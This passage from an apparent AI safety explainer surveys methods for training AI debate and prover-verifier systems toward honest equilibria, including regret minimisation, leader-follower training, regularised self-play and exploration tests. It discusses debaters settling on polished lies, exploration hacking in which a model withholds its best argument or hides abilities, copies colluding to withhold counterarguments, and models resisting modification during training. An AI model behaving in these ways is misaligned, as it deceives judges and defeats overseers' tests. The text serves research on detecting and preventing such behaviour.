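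The exact measurements by Rudolph and colleagues favoured ordinary training, and the population method did poorly in three of the five games. In a fourth game, a small version of Hex with hidden moves, several settings reached an exact equilibrium from some random seeds but not others. AlphaStar's exploiters suggest another use, in which a developer first trains debaters by ordinary means and then adds agents that only attack them.

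### Regret minimisation with an oracle

Another approach is for each player to record everything the opponent has done and play well against that record. A player's regret after T rounds is how much more it would have earned by playing its single best fixed strategy throughout. If both players' average regret per round falls below ε, the mixtures of everything each has played form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching strategies.

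Standard methods for keeping regret low update a weight for every strategy in every round, which is impossible with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, assume that the player can instead call an oracle, a procedure that returns the best strategy against the opponent's whole history. A plain oracle is not enough, because earlier work proved that, without more structure in the game, no efficient algorithm using one can guarantee regret below about √N for N strategies. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, √N is about 10¹⁵⁰.

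Random noise removes this obstacle. In each round the noisy oracle returns

the strategy i that maximises (total past payoff of i) + (random noise for i).

A random reply is harder for an opponent to anticipate and prepare for than a deterministic one. With the right amount of noise, total regret over T rounds with N strategies grows only like √(T ln N). For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, ln N is about 693, so ignoring constants, average regret falls to 0.1 after about 69,000 rounds and to 0.0031, the tolerance in the earlier prover-estimator example, after about 72 million.

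The number of rounds is manageable in principle, but the search the oracle has to do in each round is not. The oracle has to find the best of all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies against the full record. The theorem shows that a good global search leads to an equilibrium, but it gives no method for doing the search. A fresh opponent trained by gradient steps fails at the same search. In the toy game, an oracle that searched from y = 0 would return the honest answer every time.

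The noise is also hard to imitate. If it follows the Gumbel distribution, the oracle picks each strategy with a probability proportional to e raised to a multiple of its past payoff, so every possible text is equally likely at the start. But a language model sampling at random varies only among arguments it was already likely to make.

Chen and colleagues tested whether noise helps in debates between copies of GPT-3.5 about 100 reading questions. They added random errors to the judge's probabilities before showing them to the debaters, and had the debaters sample their words instead of always choosing the most likely one. With both changes, the judge picked the right answer more often than with neither (p = 0.045). The evidence is modest because they compared three kinds of noise with the control. They also did not train a model on the results, so the experiment does not test whether the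 paper's algorithm finds an equilibrium. Elad Hazan, who co-wrote the paper, called the algorithm "not yet practical" in his December 2023 talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, but thought its ideas could improve debate.

### Choosing who leads

A developer can also make one debater robust by having it commit first. In gradient training, this means letting the other debater learn faster, so that the slower debater always faces something close to a best reply.

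Suppose the critic in the toy game leads and the answerer instantly finds its best reply. While x is above 0.25, the answerer is honest, and the critic gains by becoming less suspicious. Once x drops below 0.25, the answerer switches to the polished lie, and the critic gains by becoming more suspicious. So x hovers around 0.25, the value that gives the critic its best worst-case payoff. But if the fast answerer learns in small steps from y = 0, it never switches to the lie, and x falls to 0. Making the answerer learn faster therefore helps only to the extent that its search can find better replies.

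Which player commits first matters even in very simple games. Anil and colleagues studied a toy problem in which the persuader can prove that a hidden bit is 1 but cannot forge the proof when the bit is 0. They proved that training both networks at once by gradient descent reaches the useful protocol, given suitable learning rates and a small entropy bonus for the checker. If the persuader commits first, training drives it towards messages that reveal nothing. In their experiment they updated the checker five times for each persuader update, which moves the game closer to one where the persuader commits first. Training still found the useful protocol, so five updates were evidently too few to make the persuader a true leader.

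In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day give a stronger protocol, in which the checker and the persuader exchange several messages. If the training loss is the loss on the worst question, not the average over questions, a pair of networks forms a valid proof system exactly when it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium led by the checker. A worst-case loss would also stop an answerer from hiding a lie on one question in 10,000, which barely changes the average payoff. They suggest approximating this loss by adding a network that chooses the questions, but that network must also find the rare lie.

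Making the follower learn faster than the leader brings training to a Stackelberg equilibrium only if the weights start near it. One method also corrects the leader's gradient for how the follower will react, which requires inverting a matrix with one row for each of the follower's weights. In a zero-sum game this correction vanishes once the follower's own gradient is zero, so a debate developer loses little by leaving it out. The correction matters more in prover-verifier games, because the two networks have a common interest when the true answer is yes.

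Their experiments used neither the faster follower nor the worst-case loss. In one, the researchers planted subtle bugs in half of the programs, and GPT-4o then tried to persuade a checker, GPT-4o-mini, that the programs met their specifications. Every protocol made the checker modestly more accurate than one trained alone, and the best improved accuracy by around 11%.

Debate itself reached a poor equilibrium in this experiment. The checker rejected too many programs from the start, and training made this bias worse because the training data kept only the transcripts in which the checker had guessed correctly. Hammond and Adam-Day then replaced the checker's guess with the true label in some of the transcripts and gradually changed how often they did so. The bias largely disappeared, and debate had some of the largest gains on the programs the checker had previously always got wrong. This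 remedy needs true labels, which are not available for the questions debate is meant to answer.

### Regularised self-play

Regularisation changes the game slightly so that training settles instead of circling. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, analyse a method called magnetic mirror descent. At each step, each player chooses the policy π that maximises

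(average payoff of π) − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, current policy).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The α term pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy ρ, called the magnet, and the last term keeps each step small.

If the payoff is convex-concave and η ≤ α/L², each step divides the distance from the regularised equilibrium by at least 1 + ηα. For a game with a finite table of strategies, L is the largest payoff, which is 1 in a debate scored +1 and −1. With α = 0.1 and the largest allowed η, the distance falls by about 1% per step, so reducing it by a factor of 1,000 takes about 700 steps. With α = 0.01, it takes about 69,000 steps. Without the α term, the method may never converge.

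In magnetic mirror descent, a strong pull toward the magnet speeds up convergence but moves the target further from a true equilibrium. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that exploitability never falls to zero if the magnet stays fixed. It also reports no known convergence proof for the method when the developer gradually weakens the pull or moves the magnet.

For debate, the remaining gap depends on how rare the missing argument is, as in the earlier example of a critic under such a penalty. A player can gain at most α times the logarithm of 1/p by switching to an argument, where p is the probability the magnet gives to that argument. For an argument with probability 10⁻⁶ and α = 0.1, this limit is about 1.4, which is large when payoffs range only from −1 to 1. To lower the limit to 0.0031, the developer would need an α of about 0.0002, and the thousandfold cut would then take about 140 million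 steps.

These results are for policies, but Sokota and colleagues also give a version for weights that penalises the squared distance from reference weights. In the toy game with the honest pair as the reference, the answerer's penalty for moving away from honesty would be αy²/2. At α = 0.25 this is 0.5 at y = 2, which cancels the advantage of the polished lie. Honesty is then a global equilibrium of the penalised game, but the critic is as exploitable as before, because an attacker trained without the penalty still wins 0.5. A developer who tests a regularised pair should therefore remove the penalty from the attacker's reward.

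### Exploration guarantees

The methods so far look for a better strategy. Buhl and colleagues want a way to show that none is left, and they sketch six ideas:

- train a separate model to predict how much reward more exploration would bring;
- have a trusted model answer many times, keep its best answer, and use the gain to estimate what more training should find;
- use explanations of a model's internal workings to judge whether training stopped at an equilibrium or because exploration failed;
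- perturb the weights in chosen directions to find training data that would have an unusually large effect on reward;
- deliberately train models to hack their exploration, and check whether the countermeasures work on them;
- keep training the estimator against a frozen prover, and check whether the prover's reward falls.

All six are proposals, and sampling is the closest to current practice. But sampling will rarely turn up an argument that the model almost never makes, as in Arcadia Alignment's experiments. If the trusted model is also weaker than the debaters, it may not be able to produce the argument at all. A prediction model has a related problem, because it learns from strategies that somebody has already tried. Researchers can deliberately train exploration hackers to show that a countermeasure fails, but a real debater might hide its abilities in ways they did not think to train.

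The frozen-prover test is the most concrete of the six. The developer freezes the prover and keeps training the estimator. If the prover's reward falls, the estimator could have played better, and training had not reached an equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues treat a steady reward as evidence that the prover was not hacking its exploration, but the reward can also stay steady while the answerer withholds its best argument. This happens in the second toy game, where training stops at a lie. The critic already plays perfectly there, so training it further changes nothing. To detect this, the developer also has to freeze the critic and train the answerer, and even then gradient steps may not cross the valley of lower reward.

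The test also assumes that the debater in training tries to win. If both debaters are copies of one model that withholds the same counterarguments, neither will expose the other. UK AISI's research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* proposes the same frozen-player test and lists measuring exploration hacking as an open problem. It also asks whether an entropy bonus or a Kullback–Leibler penalty could prevent exploration hacking without making training much less efficient.

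UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* raises the more basic problem that a model may want to avoid being modified if it knows it is in training. Its choices would then depend on something that the payoff f leaves out. Two such models could be at an equilibrium of their own game that is not an equilibrium of the debate game.

### Rules that widen the gap between honesty and lying

Testing and training methods leave the debate game unchanged, but protocol designers can change it so that an honest debater earns more reward than a dishonest one, and earns it sooner.

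The smaller the payoff gap, the more precise training has to be. In prover-estimator debate with ρ = 2, an honest prover can count on an average payoff of 0.0625 when the argument has three levels and about 0.0005 when it has ten. If the payoff of a single debate has a standard deviation of about 1, a developer needs roughly 1,000 debates to measure the larger payoff with a standard error of half its size, but about 16 million for the smaller one. Training also needs more samples when the payoff is smaller, so rules that allow shorter or more stable arguments would help.

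Multiplying every reward by ten would not help, because the noise and the valleys would also grow tenfold. In the second toy game, the good honest argument would earn 5 more than the lie instead of 0.5, but the valley would deepen from −1.12 to −11.2, so gradient training would still return to the lie.

Rewarding the intermediate steps would let the answerer leave the poor equilibrium. Suppose the judge gives partial credit for an incomplete honest argument, worth cy to an answerer at y. The payoff then rises all the way from the lie to the good honest argument if c is at least 1.34. In a real debate, however, a judge who cannot tell which answer is honest may also give partial credit to a lie. Splitting the argument into pieces that the judge can check separately would make the credit more reliable.

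Buhl and colleagues want, among other improvements, protocols whose equilibria take less computation to reach, which they expect gradient training to find more often. They also want to prevent a debater from defining a term one way in one subclaim and differently in another. A judge who sees only one branch of the argument cannot notice this. Cross-examination can expose it by penalising inconsistent answers, but prover-estimator debate does not include cross-examination. They also suggest letting debaters block questions on which human judges are likely to be biased.

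A protocol with stronger equilibria can still be worse to train. Hammond and Adam-Day tested a form of cross-examination in which the checker questions two persuaders who cannot communicate with each other. In theory, this protocol can settle harder problems than one with a single persuader, and on the programming task it left the fewest programs that the checker always misjudged. But neither it nor debate brought any improvement on a simpler task, deciding whether two small networks of connected points have the same structure. A protocol with one persuader and several rounds taught the checker to solve that task almost perfectly. The checker needed only to pick a point in one network and ask the persuader for its match in the other, a method that Hammond and Adam-Day say is harder to learn with two persuaders.
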